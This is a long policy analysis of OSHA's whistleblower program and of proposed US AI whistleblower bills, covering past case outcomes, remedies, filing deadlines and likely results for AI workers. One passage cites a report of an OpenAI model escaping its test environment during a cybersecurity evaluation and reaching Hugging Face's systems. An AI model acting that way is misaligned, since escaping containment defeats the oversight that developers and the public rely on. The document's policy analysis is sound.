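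### What happens to cases that leave OSHA

Amy Stroupe, a fraud investigator at the bank BB&T, helped uncover a Ponzi scheme that had borrowed $20 million from the bank. She claimed BB&T fired her for pushing too hard on the investigation. OSHA found no retaliation, but a judge called it "virtually unfathomable" that the bank would fire such a highly regarded employee over one or two minor issues. The two sides then settled on undisclosed terms, and BB&T denied any wrongdoing.

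Reversals like this were rare in Moberly's data, but workers could also gain from an appeal by settling. Of the cases that employers had won at OSHA and that went on to a judge, 17% settled and workers withdrew 41%. Of all workers before the judges, 21% settled or won, or 36% excluding withdrawals and cases sent to arbitration. The 36% is close to GAO's finding that a third of cases ended in a settlement or a win in 2007.

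Withdrawals are harder to interpret. Of the 92 workers who withdrew before a judge's decision, 45 said they were going to federal court, a third gave no reason, and a few admitted they couldn't prove their case. The withdrawn cases therefore probably included some of the best claims and some of the worst.

Moberly wrote in 2012 that nobody had completed a study of how Sarbanes-Oxley cases fared in federal court, so he looked for indirect evidence in how many workers chose to go there. If the courts had treated workers better than the department did, more should have moved to court over time, but the share who did stayed between 10% and 17% for a decade. At least four federal appeals courts had also adopted the Review Board's requirement of a specific link to fraud.

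A steady share could also mean that few workers can afford a lawsuit, however good their chances. From 2018 to 2023, workers took 11% of Sarbanes-Oxley complaints to court before OSHA ruled, so the broader law does not seem to have caused a surge in lawsuits either.

### Whether the laws deter retaliation or misconduct

A whistleblower law could work well even if few workers win, as long as fear of complaints makes companies behave better. OSHA's records are a poor way to test this because they include only workers who reported something, suffered for it and then filed a complaint. A rise in complaints could mean that retaliation had become more common or that workers had more faith in OSHA. Moberly warned that he could not tell from his results whether whistleblowing or retaliation had increased.

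Surveys include workers who never file a complaint, but their results vary widely. Moberly cites the Ethics Resource Center, which found that the share of employees reporting retaliation after they disclosed misconduct rose from 12% in 2007 to 22% in 2011. He also cites Dyck and colleagues, who found that 82% of employee whistleblowers in fraud cases from 1996 to 2004 had suffered retaliation. Those whistleblowers had exposed frauds serious enough to become known, so we would expect them to have faced much more retaliation than the average employee who reports a problem.

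The increase after 2007 doesn't show that the laws failed, because employers were cutting jobs during the recession and stronger legal protection may have persuaded people to make riskier reports.

The 2008 financial crisis was a hard test for Sarbanes-Oxley, which Congress had passed partly to get employees to expose fraud earlier. David Michaels, who took over OSHA in 2009, told the Center for Public Integrity that few people on Wall Street or in the mortgage industry had come forward. Moberly put more of the blame on executives and regulators, arguing that they had ignored employees who tried to report problems with subprime loans. If Moberly is right, protecting those employees from retaliation would not have been enough to stop the misconduct.

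Many judges denied whistleblower protection to employees of subsidiaries until Congress covered them in 2010. Researchers could study deterrence properly by comparing accounting fraud at subsidiaries and public companies before and after that change, though other parts of the same law, including its cash rewards for whistleblowers, would complicate the comparison.

### Which explanations survive

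Settlement is the best-supported explanation for why merit findings in particular are so rare. Narrow readings of the law clearly defeated many early Sarbanes-Oxley complaints, but they are a poor explanation for the low merit rate since 2011. Weak claims must account for some of the dismissals, but probably not all, since other free complaint systems have higher success rates.

The hardest thing to determine is whether investigators applied the wrong legal test or had too little time. An investigator who misunderstands the burden of proof and one who is rushing may both accept the company's claim that the complainant performed poorly, and their decision letters would look the same. It is also hard to tell weak claims from narrow readings of the law, because an employer's lawyer can see a frivolous complaint where a whistleblower advocate sees a dismissal on a technicality. Independent reviewers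 would need to reinvestigate a random sample of dismissed complaints, including those that failed on legal points, to separate these explanations.

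## What the AI whistleblower bills would send to the Labor Department

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would put AI workers through the same process as airline and railroad whistleblowers, then let them take their cases to federal court after 180 days. It would give the Labor Department no money or staff for the extra cases. It also sets no deadline of its own for the first complaint, so workers would probably have only 90 days to file. Congress does not appear to have passed the bill or any related proposal by early December 2026.

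### Which workers and reports the bill covers

Three Republican and three Democratic U.S. senators introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. It covers current and former employees and independent contractors of almost any business that pays people to work. These businesses include AI developers as well as hospitals, banks and other companies that only use AI.

The bill protects reports about:

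- a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise obtain a state-of-the-art AI system;
- a violation of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI;
- a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

The bill protects workers who report a problem they reasonably believe exists, even if they turn out to be wrong. They have to report it to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, Congress, a supervisor, or someone else at the company with the power to deal with it. The bill also protects people who testify or help in an official investigation, but not a worker who goes to a journalist.

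The danger clause matters most for AI safety, because much of what worries people inside AI companies is legal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) gives the example of an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An employee who foresaw this and warned the government might not have been able to cite a broken law. Federal protections for private-sector workers generally cover specific kinds of wrongdoing, and most states protect only reports of illegal conduct.

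The wording of the clause may still weaken workers' protection. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but want Congress to delete the words about a failure to respond appropriately, which they say appear in no other federal whistleblower law. They argue that a worker would have to show both the danger and the inadequate response, and that a company could defend itself by pointing to any response, however cosmetic.

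This seems somewhat overstated, since a reasonable belief that the response was inadequate should be enough. But an investigator would have to decide whether that belief was reasonable. If a company ran two more weeks of tests after an engineer's warning, the investigator would have to judge whether a sensible engineer could think that was too little. OSHA's investigators have rarely faced questions like this, and they would have no AI regulator with decades of rules to consult.

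The clause on federal law is much broader than the bill's title suggests. It covers any violation committed during the use of AI, so it could protect a hospital employee who reports that the billing department used an AI system to overcharge Medicare. The bill excludes common commercial products with embedded AI, such as word processors, but still covers a lot of other software. As AI spreads, lawyers could add an AI claim to many ordinary retaliation complaints, particularly because the bill's remedies are generous. The department would then receive more cases than employees of AI companies alone would file.

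The bill would not protect some people who work closely with AI models. Gitau and colleagues point to researchers at independent organizations who test a company's model before its release, often under a partnership rather than a paid contract. Because the AI company doesn't pay them, it isn't their employer under the bill, and they would have no claim if it retaliated. The bill also leaves out violations of state law, although states have moved faster than Congress in regulating AI. To be protected, an employee who reported a breach of California's AI safety law would also have to show a federal violation or a substantial danger.

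### The enforcement clause

A worker who suffers retaliation would file a complaint with the Secretary of Labor. The bill would apply the AIR21 procedure, including its burdens of proof, which favor the worker. The worker could sue in federal district court if the Secretary has issued no final decision after 180 days, unless the worker caused the delay in bad faith. Either side could then demand a jury.

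The bill makes one change to the AIR21 procedure that could affect public safety. Under the aviation law, the department has to notify the Federal Aviation Administration when it receives a complaint. The AI bill instead requires notice to the employer and everyone else named in the complaint, and it doesn't name a regulator to notify. OSHA could still pass the information on, as it does under other statutes, but its staff would have to decide which agency should get a report about a dangerous model. OSHA has often failed to make such referrals even when the right agency was obvious.

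A worker who wins would get:

- reinstatement with the same seniority;
- twice the back pay owed, with interest;
- compensatory damages, including legal costs and expert witness fees;
- any other remedy that the Secretary or the court considers appropriate.

For a researcher with a $300,000 salary who spent a year out of work, the doubled back pay would come to $600,000 before interest. But AI companies often pay employees partly in equity, which the bill doesn't mention. According to Gitau and colleagues, the case law on unvested equity is unsettled.

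A worker's equity can be worth more than their salary. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after media coverage, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The bill covers retaliation after employment ends, and a judge could probably include lost equity in the damages, but a worker negotiating a settlement would be better off if the law explicitly included it.

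The bill would also prevent companies from using contracts to take these rights away. An employer could not enforce an agreement requiring arbitration or mediation before the worker files a complaint. Without this provision, an arbitration clause could keep the case away from both the department and a jury.

Gitau and colleagues want several additions, including fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue and a presumption that any punishment within 90 days of a report is retaliation. They also want Congress to allow relief as soon as there is reasonable cause to believe retaliation occurred. The AIR21 procedure already provides for a reinstatement order at that point, so the bill may need less change on this point than they suggest, though the worker would still have to wait for OSHA to finish investigating.

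### The 90-day trap

The bill sets time limits for going to court but none for filing a complaint with the Secretary. The aviation law's procedure, which the bill adopts, allows 90 days to file, and the department would most likely apply that limit. Most of the other statutes with a kick-out allow 180 days.

The time limits for suing in court look much more generous. A worker has six years from the retaliation, or three years from when they learned or should have learned the important facts, with an absolute limit of ten years. If either of the first two limits could bar a lawsuit by itself, nobody could sue after six years and the ten-year limit would have no effect. Gitau and colleagues therefore seem right to read the bill as allowing whichever date is later.

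But those years would help only workers who had already filed with the department, because the bill lets workers sue in federal court only after filing a complaint there and waiting 180 days. An engineer who spent four months looking for a new job before calling a lawyer would probably have lost the chance both to file a complaint and to sue. Even a careful reader can miss the department's deadline, because the comparison table by Gitau and colleagues lists only the court limits under "statute of limitations".

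Congress could fix the problem with one sentence that gives workers 180 days or longer to file. This would matter most for people who don't realize at first that the company retaliated against them, because the filing period starts when they learn of the punishment, even if they find evidence of the reason for it only later.

Nothing in the bill would pay for the investigations, so they would fall to a program that is already short of staff.

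### The defense bill amendment and the House proposals

The official entry for the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) shows that the bill was introduced on May 15, 2025 and referred to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. The referral was still the latest action in June 2026, according to the page *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* on the bill-tracking site Legisletter.

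In June 2026 its sponsors, Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons, offered nearly identical protections as an amendment (S.Amdt. 6115) to the annual defense policy bill, according to Sayidali and colleagues. Congress treats the defense bill as must-pass, so the amendment had a better chance of a vote than a stand-alone bill stuck in committee.

Grassley's AI whistleblower amendment does not seem to have had a vote. The Congressional Record shows that the Senate ordered his other amendments to the same bill "to lie on the table", setting them aside for possible use later, and it presumably did the same with this one. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defense policy bill, but the Senate's version was still the one from the Armed Services Committee.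 In November, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of a separate spending bill, still cited the policy bill by its Senate number, so the policy bill had probably not become law. The negotiators who write the final text could still add the AI provisions.

House members Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026. They were seeking comments before formally introducing it, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*. The draft's whistleblower section is narrower than the Senate bill. It would protect employees and contractors who report a violation of federal AI law, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. The summary mentions no protection for reports of dangers that break no law.

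The remedies are nearly the same and include reinstatement and double back pay. But the summary doesn't name an agency or court to hear complaints, so it is unclear whether these cases would reach the Labor Department.

Outside its whistleblower provisions, the draft would authorize $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body. Its provisions on labor market data would let the Labor Secretary hire up to 20 AI experts. The Secretary could presumably lend one to a whistleblower investigator who needed help understanding a model evaluation.

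The draft would also block, for three years, state laws that specifically target the development of AI models. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, describes the draft as turning the leading state whistleblower protections into national standards. But if the block covered California's whistleblower provisions, workers there could lose a right to sue and gain a federal claim that covers fewer dangers.

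Many observers thought the draft was unlikely to get through committee or the House because some companies and members of Congress opposed it, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. In July, Obernolte introduced a smaller bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes as drawn from the larger draft. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists audits, incident reports and risk assessments among the bill's contents, but no whistleblower protections. The sponsors may have dropped them to make the bill easier to pass, or the summary may have left them out.

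In late August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was still pressing for a September committee session on the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). Committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

| Proposal | Where a retaliation complaint would go | Last known step | When this Congress ends |
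|---|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792, H.R. 3460) | Secretary of Labor, then federal court after 180 days | In committee | Lapses |
| Defense bill amendment (S.Amdt. 6115) | Nearly identical terms | Offered in June 2026 | Lapses unless the final defense act includes it |
| Great American AI Act | Not stated in the official summary | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Has to start as a new bill |
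| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | No whistleblower terms reported | Introduced in July 2026 | Lapses |

This Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Bills that have not become law by then lapse, and their sponsors have to reintroduce them and go through committee again. The sponsors can reuse the same text, but they could also add a filing deadline.

### Who in the department would get the complaints

The AI bill assigns whistleblower complaints to the Secretary of Labor and never mentions OSHA. Legisletter says an AI worker would file first with OSHA's whistleblower program. That is probably how it would work today, but the department would decide that, since the bill doesn't. When Congress has given the department new whistleblower laws, the department has passed them on to OSHA, according to the companion volume to OSHA's fiscal 2027 budget justification.

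The administration wants to end that arrangement by moving 24 statutes, all except section 11(c), to the proposed Office of Civil Rights, along with 38 of the program's 114 staff. OSHA would keep the other 76 staff and $16.7 million. An AI statute would fit with the 24 that move, so its complaints would most likely go to the new office.

That office would have 110 staff and $35.4 million, but whistleblower cases would be only part of its work. It would also handle discrimination complaints from the department's own employees and complaints about federally funded job training, and oversee federal contractors' duties toward veterans and disabled people. Of the 110 positions, 38 would come from OSHA and 23 from the department's existing civil rights center. The other 49 are presumably for the work on contractors.

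The budget figures look unfinished. They list the whole $35.4 million as pay and benefits, or about $320,000 per employee, compared with about $180,000 in OSHA's whistleblower program in 2026. Some of that money would probably have to cover rent, travel and other costs missing from the table. The office also has no performance measures yet.

The administration's main arguments for the move are that the other statutes have greatly slowed OSHA's work and weakened its enforcement of section 11(c), and that a separate office would find it easier to hire and train investigators who understand particular laws, especially complicated financial ones.

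The first reason is weak because nearly all the growth in docketed cases since 2009 came under section 11(c). Cases under the other laws tend to take longer, but moving them to another office doesn't reduce the total work.

The argument about expertise is stronger. GAO found years ago that investigators had no securities specialists to consult, and an office that hired for subject knowledge could add someone who understood AI systems. But the same documents say that employees across the office's programs would cross-train, which could leave them as generalists again, handling veterans' complaints about contractors as well as engineers' complaints about AI models.

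Critics doubt that the office would have enough staff. Richard Miller, a former labor policy director for House Democrats, told Bloomberg Law that "those other cases are going to rot" in a smaller office with a fraction of the money. He called the plan "boxology" and said the government should instead fund OSHA to clear its backlog.

The planned split is roughly fair by number of complaints, since about 30% of complaints fall under the 24 statutes and a third of the staff would move with them. It looks less fair by workload. If each of these complaints took twice as much work as a section 11(c) complaint, they would need about 53 of the 114 staff, 15 more than would move under the budget. The administration says these cases may take longer to investigate. Miller's prediction is still too strong, because other staff in the new office could help, though the plan doesn't guarantee that they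 would.

Workers could also have trouble with complaints that fall under both OSHA and the new office. Hema Steele, a lawyer at Conn Maciel Carey, told Bloomberg Law that whistleblowers often file under section 11(c) and another statute at once, and worried that employers would face overlapping investigations. A warehouse worker who reported that an AI-controlled robot had nearly hit a colleague might have claims under both section 11(c) and the AI bill. OSHA and the new office would then have to agree on which of them would interview the witnesses, or each interview them separately. According to Miller, disputes over how to divide the statutes also stalled earlier proposals for a separate whistleblower office.

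Congress does not seem to have decided on the plan. In June, House Republicans proposed a bill that would follow much of the administration's request and cut the Labor Department's funding by 27%, or $3.7 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *House Republicans Eye Major Funding Cut for Labor Department* (2026). The bill would abolish the office that oversees contractors' duties toward veterans and disabled people. Statutes impose those duties, so the department would need to assign their oversight to another office, which would make the new office more useful to it.

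The plan would be harder to get through the Senate. Senator Patty Murray, the senior Democrat on the Appropriations Committee, vowed to throw the president's budget "in the trash". David Cohen, who runs a consulting firm, predicted that the plan would be "dead on arrival". Congress had given the contractor office $100 million for fiscal 2026 after the administration tried to defund it.

The spending bills for fiscal 2027, which began on October 1, were late. On November 15, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026) was still a draft awaiting committee action. Like that draft, the House's Labor bill will lapse if it isn't enacted before this Congress ends.

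The plan to move the whistleblower statutes might go ahead even then, if the attorneys quoted by Bloomberg Law are right that it needs no new legislation. Congress could make the move difficult by refusing to fund the new office. It could also specify in the AI bill which office handles AI complaints, though that would make it harder for the department to fix a bad choice later.

### Laws that let workers go straight to court

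California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI developers, already lets covered employees sue over retaliation in state court without first filing with the Labor Department. The burdens of proof are essentially the same as in the AI bill. The employee can also ask the judge for a temporary order while the case continues, so someone facing dismissal could seek help from a court within days or weeks instead of waiting for OSHA to finish an investigation.

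SB 53 protects far fewer people than the federal bill would. Its main protections cover only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an ordinary software engineer who noticed a problem might not qualify. The danger an employee reports must also be catastrophic, which Sayidali and colleagues summarize as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. A report that the company broke SB 53 does not have to meet that threshold. The federal bill would cover smaller dangers and almost any worker, in every state.

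The Dodd-Frank Act also lets whistleblowers go straight to federal court, where they can win reinstatement and double back pay. Its time limits of six, three and ten years are the same as the AI bill's. They make sense in Dodd-Frank because the lawsuit is the first step. The AI bill's drafters seem to have combined those limits with a procedure that requires a complaint to the department first, which would explain why the bill allows years to sue but probably only 90 days to file the complaint.

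Dodd-Frank would help few AI workers. It covers violations of securities law, so an engineer would have to argue, for example, that the company had misled investors about the safety of its models. The Supreme Court also ruled in 2018 that the law protects only people who have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Most employees would probably tell a manager first, and they would have no claim under Dodd-Frank if the company fired them before they contacted the commission. The AI bill would protect them as soon as they reported the problem to the manager.

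Going straight to court can also cost a whistleblower more. OSHA investigates for free, and its findings can push a company to settle before either side has spent much on lawyers. A lawsuit requires a lawyer from the start. A well-paid AI researcher is more likely to be able to afford one than most people who file with OSHA, but a contractor paid by the hour to label training data probably can't.

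Congress could let every AI worker choose between filing with the Labor Department and suing in federal court. Gitau and colleagues propose this choice for outside evaluators, who could sue when the department's process doesn't suit them. With that choice, workers with lawyers could avoid the 180-day wait, and a worker who missed the 90-day deadline could still sue. The department would also have fewer cases to investigate, which matters for a bill that gives it no additional staff.

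## Estimating how AI complaints would fare

If the Labor Department investigated 50 AI retaliation complaints a year, about 10 would probably end in a settlement or merit finding and around 30 in a dismissal. This assumes that AI workers would do about as well as earlier whistleblowers with similar rights. AI workers differ from them in several ways, some of which would help their complaints and some of which would hurt.

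### Fifty complaints at past rates

The table applies three sets of past results to 50 docketed complaints. The first two are OSHA's aviation and Sarbanes-Oxley outcomes for fiscal 2018 to 2023. The third combines outcomes under the three newest statutes in OSHA's tables, which cover tax fraud, money laundering and criminal antitrust violations. OSHA had closed only 143 cases under them by the end of 2023, so their rates are the least reliable.

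| Past rates used | Merit | Settled | Dismissed | Left for court | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation (AIR21) | 1.3 | 8.4 | 34.1 | 0 | 6.2 |
| Corporate fraud (Sarbanes-Oxley) | 0.6 | 9.7 | 29.0 | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Three newest statutes | 1.4 | 7.3 | 30.8 | 3.8 | 6.6 |

The figure of 50 complaints a year is only an illustration and may be too high. OSHA has docketed about 5 cases a year under the antitrust law, 6 to 10 under the money laundering law and 4 to 38 under the tax law. But Sarbanes-Oxley produced more than 160 complaints a year at first, and the AI bill covers almost any business that uses AI. At Sarbanes-Oxley rates, 10 complaints a year would lead to two settlements a year and one merit finding every nine years.

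These complaints have also passed screening. If AI complaints passed at the average rate for all statutes, about one in four, 50 investigations would mean roughly 210 people had filed.

Even if the rates are right, results would vary a lot from year to year. At Sarbanes-Oxley rates, there would be a 57% chance of no merit findings in a given year, and the number of settlements could easily range from 5 to 15. Congress would need several years of results to tell whether the law was working.

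Some of the workers whose complaints OSHA dismissed would win or settle later. In 2007, administrative law judges closed about 11 cases in the worker's favor for every 100 that OSHA closed under statutes that allow a hearing. At that rate, about 5 more of the 50 AI workers would win or settle, for a total of around 15. The total leaves out anyone who would win or settle in federal court, because OSHA doesn't track those cases.

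### Why Sarbanes-Oxley is probably the closer match

The AI bill takes its procedure from the aviation law, but Sarbanes-Oxley uses the same burdens of proof and also lets workers go to federal court after 180 days, as the AI bill would. Its complainants are also more like AI researchers, since many work in offices and the evidence is often in email and internal documents.

The aviation law is closer in that it concerns physical danger rather than fraud and gives workers 90 days to file, as the AI bill probably would. Sarbanes-Oxley complainants had 180 days in the years the table covers, so AI workers would probably lose a few more cases for filing late. The estimate is about 10 favorable outcomes under either law. The choice of law mostly affects how many workers leave OSHA for court.

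The most similar past case involved two scientists at Exxon Mobil. *Gulden v. Exxon Mobil Corporation* (Phipps, 2024), an appeals court opinion, describes how Lindsey Gulden and Damian Burch, who both have PhDs, analyzed the company's oil reserves in Texas and New Mexico. They believed Exxon had assumed it could drill faster than it could, and so had overvalued production by about $20 billion. They objected internally. In September 2020 *The Wall Street Journal* published similar allegations from unnamed sources, and within three months Exxon had fired both scientists.

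Two fired Exxon employees filed complaints with the Labor Department in February 2021. In October 2022, OSHA ordered Exxon to reinstate them and pay more than $800,000, according to the US Department of Labor. Exxon said it had fired one for mishandling proprietary information and the other partly for a "negative attitude", but OSHA did not accept those reasons.

The scientists never got their jobs back through that order. Exxon refused to comply, and a federal district court said it had no power to enforce a preliminary order. The scientists appealed. In June 2024, when the department's case had been open for more than 1,150 days, they used the kick-out to sue Exxon over the firings. The department then closed its case, which canceled the order, so the appeals court dismissed their appeal.

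The appeals court did not decide whether federal courts can enforce OSHA's preliminary reinstatement orders. It set aside the lower court's ruling and dismissed the case only because the order no longer existed. The law firm Proskauer reads the decision as a sign that federal courts are unlikely to enforce such orders, and it may be right.

In the Exxon case, OSHA's investigators sided with two technical experts against one of the world's largest companies, which is encouraging for AI workers. But the decision took 20 months and Exxon ignored it, so the case is discouraging about remedies.

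### Differences that could help AI workers

AI researchers are paid far more than most people who file with OSHA. In self-reported data cited by Gitau and colleagues, median pay for Anthropic engineers is about $557,000 a year, including equity. Many AI researchers could hire a lawyer and live on savings for a year, so they would be under less financial pressure to accept a poor settlement.

This could raise the value of settlements without raising their number. The average Sarbanes-Oxley payment in 2007, about $134,000, is less than three months of that engineer's pay. Some AI workers would turn down such an offer and wait to sue. Many more than the five or six workers in the table could then leave OSHA for court, and OSHA would count fewer favorable outcomes even though workers were doing better.

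Having few cases could also help, because each would attract attention. OpenAI dropped its threat to Daniel Kokotajlo's equity after media coverage, without an order from a court or agency. But investigators would get little practice with AI complaints. Fifty a year would average five for each of OSHA's ten regions, and many investigators would never see one.

AI companies do much of their work in chat channels, shared documents and code, and these dated records should help workers prove what they reported and when. But a recent case against Salesforce, a software company, shows that a clear record may not be enough.

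Karl Wirth, a senior vice president at Salesforce, warned colleagues in Slack messages that the company was about to announce a "real-time" product that was months from being ready. Salesforce fired him two days after the last of these messages. *Federal judge tosses SOX whistleblower retaliation claim* (Berkman, 2026) reports that the judge thought a jury could find it reasonable for Wirth to believe that shareholders would be misled. Wirth still lost, because the judge thought the messages read like ordinary worries about a schedule and did not alert Salesforce to possible whistleblowing.

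Another judge ruled the other way that spring, letting a claim by a production engineer at Pacific Coast Energy go forward. The engineer admitted that he had never explicitly reported fraud, and most of his concerns were technical disagreements, according to National Law Review's *SOX Whistleblower Claim Survives Summary Judgment Despite No Explicit Allegation of Fraud* (2026).

AI workers could easily run into the same problem as Wirth. An engineer who writes that "the evaluations aren't finished and we shouldn't ship" may be warning of a public danger, but a manager could read it as a complaint about the timetable. Royston Delaney, a Massachusetts lawyer quoted by Berkman, advises employees who suspect fraud to say so directly and in writing. AI workers would similarly be safer if they named the danger and the people it could hurt.

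The AI bill's wording would help some technical workers whom Sarbanes-Oxley does not protect. Attaullah Baig, who worked on security at WhatsApp, complained to OSHA after its parent company, Meta, fired him. OSHA dismissed the complaint in April 2025, according to letters Meta gave to CyberScoop. Baig sued, and in March 2026 a judge dismissed the case because Baig had not adequately tied his security concerns to securities violations or fraud, but left him free to try again, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader's Retaliation Lawsuit* (2026). Under the AI bill, someone who reported that thieves could steal an advanced model would not need to mention shareholders.

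### Differences that could hurt them

OSHA's investigators have no training in AI, and no regulator sets detailed rules for them to check a company's conduct against. This would probably hurt AI workers less than one might expect. OSHA could rule for the Exxon scientists without working out how fast Exxon could drill, because it only had to decide whether their belief was reasonable and why Exxon had fired them. Wirth and Baig lost on legal points, so a software expert could not have helped them. These are only a few cases, though, and an investigator who doesn't understand an engineer's warning may be too quick to accept the company's explanation of it.

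Trade secrets look like a more serious problem. An AI safety researcher can rarely describe a danger without using confidential information, which gives the company another reason to fire them. In October 2026 three former OpenAI employees said the company had punished them for being outspoken about safety. OpenAI said it had fired them for mishandling sensitive information (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). The researchers said the firings would make safety staff afraid to raise concerns (CBS News, 2026, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*).

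Either side could be right, and an investigator would have to find out which by looking at how OpenAI had treated other employees who handled similar information the same way. OpenAI would hold most of that evidence, and OSHA could not subpoena it under the AI bill's procedure.

The AI bill would give companies a stronger confidentiality defense than Exxon had. OSHA treated communication with *The Wall Street Journal* about Exxon's alleged violations as protected under Sarbanes-Oxley. The AI bill doesn't protect reports to journalists, so a company could argue that it fired someone over a suspected leak rather than an earlier internal warning. The Senate text also protects only a "lawful act", so a company could claim that a researcher broke trade secret law, and lost protection, by copying files to show a regulator.

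The phrase "failure to appropriately respond" could defeat other claims, and Gitau and colleagues expect courts to take years to settle its meaning. Early Sarbanes-Oxley cases suggest how much a dispute over wording could matter, since half of OSHA's early rulings against workers rested at least partly on the law's scope. If 50 AI complaints had the same results as Sarbanes-Oxley complaints from 2002 to 2005, about 7 would end in a settlement or merit finding, rather than 10.

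Workers who win their cases could still lose a lot of money because much of their pay is equity. Gitau and colleagues report that equity makes up 44% to 57% of pay at Anthropic, which would be $245,000 to $317,000 a year for the median engineer. Doubling the cash part of back pay would roughly make up for one year of lost equity, but not for several years of unvested shares. It is uncertain whether a court would count those shares, and a company could use this to push for a low settlement.

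Workers on employer-sponsored visas who lose their jobs can also lose the right to live in the United States, and they might have to leave long before OSHA finished investigating. Double back pay would be little help to someone who had already moved a family abroad and lost years of progress toward permanent residency. Many would probably never report a danger, so they would not appear in any count of complaints.

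The differences don't justify moving the estimate far from 10 favorable outcomes in 50. High pay and a broader law should help, but confidentiality claims and an undefined phrase could cancel much of that benefit during the investigation. The differences matter more afterwards. AI workers with lawyers would probably take their cases to court more often than earlier whistleblowers did, while contractors and visa holders would have to accept whatever outcome they got from the department.

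### What can happen in 180 days

AI companies release new models several times a year, so a company could release the model a worker warned about, and perhaps replace it, before the worker could go to court.

Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI fired a safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of the executive objecting to a risky product launch. OpenAI said it fired the executive for an unrelated reason, which the executive denies. If the AI bill had been law, a complaint filed on January 31 could not have reached federal court until July 30. By August 20, Sayidali and colleagues were writing about the OpenAI model that had reached Hugging Face's systems.

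OSHA might finish some investigations within 180 days, but its targets for 2026 and 2027 allow the average open case to be older than that. If OSHA dismissed a complaint early and the worker didn't object in time, the dismissal would become final and the worker could no longer use the kick-out.

Going to court doesn't guarantee a fast decision either. Wirth sued Salesforce in July 2023 and lost without a trial in spring 2026. The case took almost three years, slightly longer than the 32 months an average case might take to go through every stage at the Labor Department.

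Even an immediate ruling would not ensure that anyone examined the danger the worker reported, because the investigator or judge has no power to test the model or stop its release. If the worker settles, the case may end without anyone outside the company examining it.

The AI bill names no agency to receive the safety report. Congress could name one, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and require the department to forward each complaint to it within a few days. The agency would also need the authority and staff to act on the complaints. Until then, a worker who wants the danger examined should report it separately to a regulator or to Congress, and the bill would protect that report.

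### Which proposed changes the evidence supports

**Direct suit.** Letting workers go straight to court would help those who already plan to leave OSHA's process and sue. About one in nine complainants does this under Sarbanes-Oxley, and the share would probably be higher among AI workers. They could immediately use a court's power to make the company hand over documents, which OSHA lacks in these cases. This matters most when the company says it acted because the worker breached confidentiality.

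Some AI workers already sue without going through the department. In June 2026 a former xAI engineer sued the company, claiming it had illegally fired him for raising safety concerns, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026).

The results for Wirth and Baig suggest that whistleblowers may not fare much better in court than at OSHA. But letting them sue directly would cost the government little.

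**Early injunctions.** Gitau and colleagues propose copying a California law that lets the state labor commissioner, after finding reasonable cause, ask a court to restore a worker's job during the case. Such an order would address the problem that delay makes worst, but it would come too late to help much if OSHA had to finish its investigation first.

The federal law on mine safety works faster. The Labor Department can ask for a miner's temporary reinstatement while still investigating, and it only has to show that the complaint is not frivolous. In one case from the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission, a miner named Koslop complained on October 28, 2024 about being fired for pointing out safety violations. After a hearing, a judge ordered temporary reinstatement, apparently about four months after the complaint.

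How often miners get this help depends heavily on the officials in charge. The US Department of Labor made an average of six requests a year from 1993 to 2008 and 25 a year from 2009 to 2012. An AI law that left these requests to the department could become nearly useless under an administration that did not want to make them. Congress could avoid this by letting workers ask a judge themselves.

Employers object that the standard is too easy to meet, and Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents them, calls it "astoundingly low". Two federal appeals courts have also rejected continuing reinstatement after the department finds no merit in the complaint. Since OSHA would probably dismiss around 30 of the 50 AI complaints, a rule this generous would temporarily reinstate many people who later lost.

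An AI company could also reasonably object to restoring model access to someone it suspected of leaking. A judge could instead order the company to keep paying the worker and let their equity continue to vest, without restoring access. Six months of pay for the median Anthropic engineer would be about $280,000, which a large AI company could easily afford. Continued employment might also protect a visa holder's status, though the bill would need to provide for this clearly.

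California presumes retaliation when a company punishes a worker within 90 days of a report, unless the company shows otherwise. Copying that rule, as Gitau and colleagues suggest, would address a step where OSHA has rejected many claims. In the early Sarbanes-Oxley cases decided only on motive, 84 of 121 workers failed to persuade OSHA that their report had contributed to the punishment.

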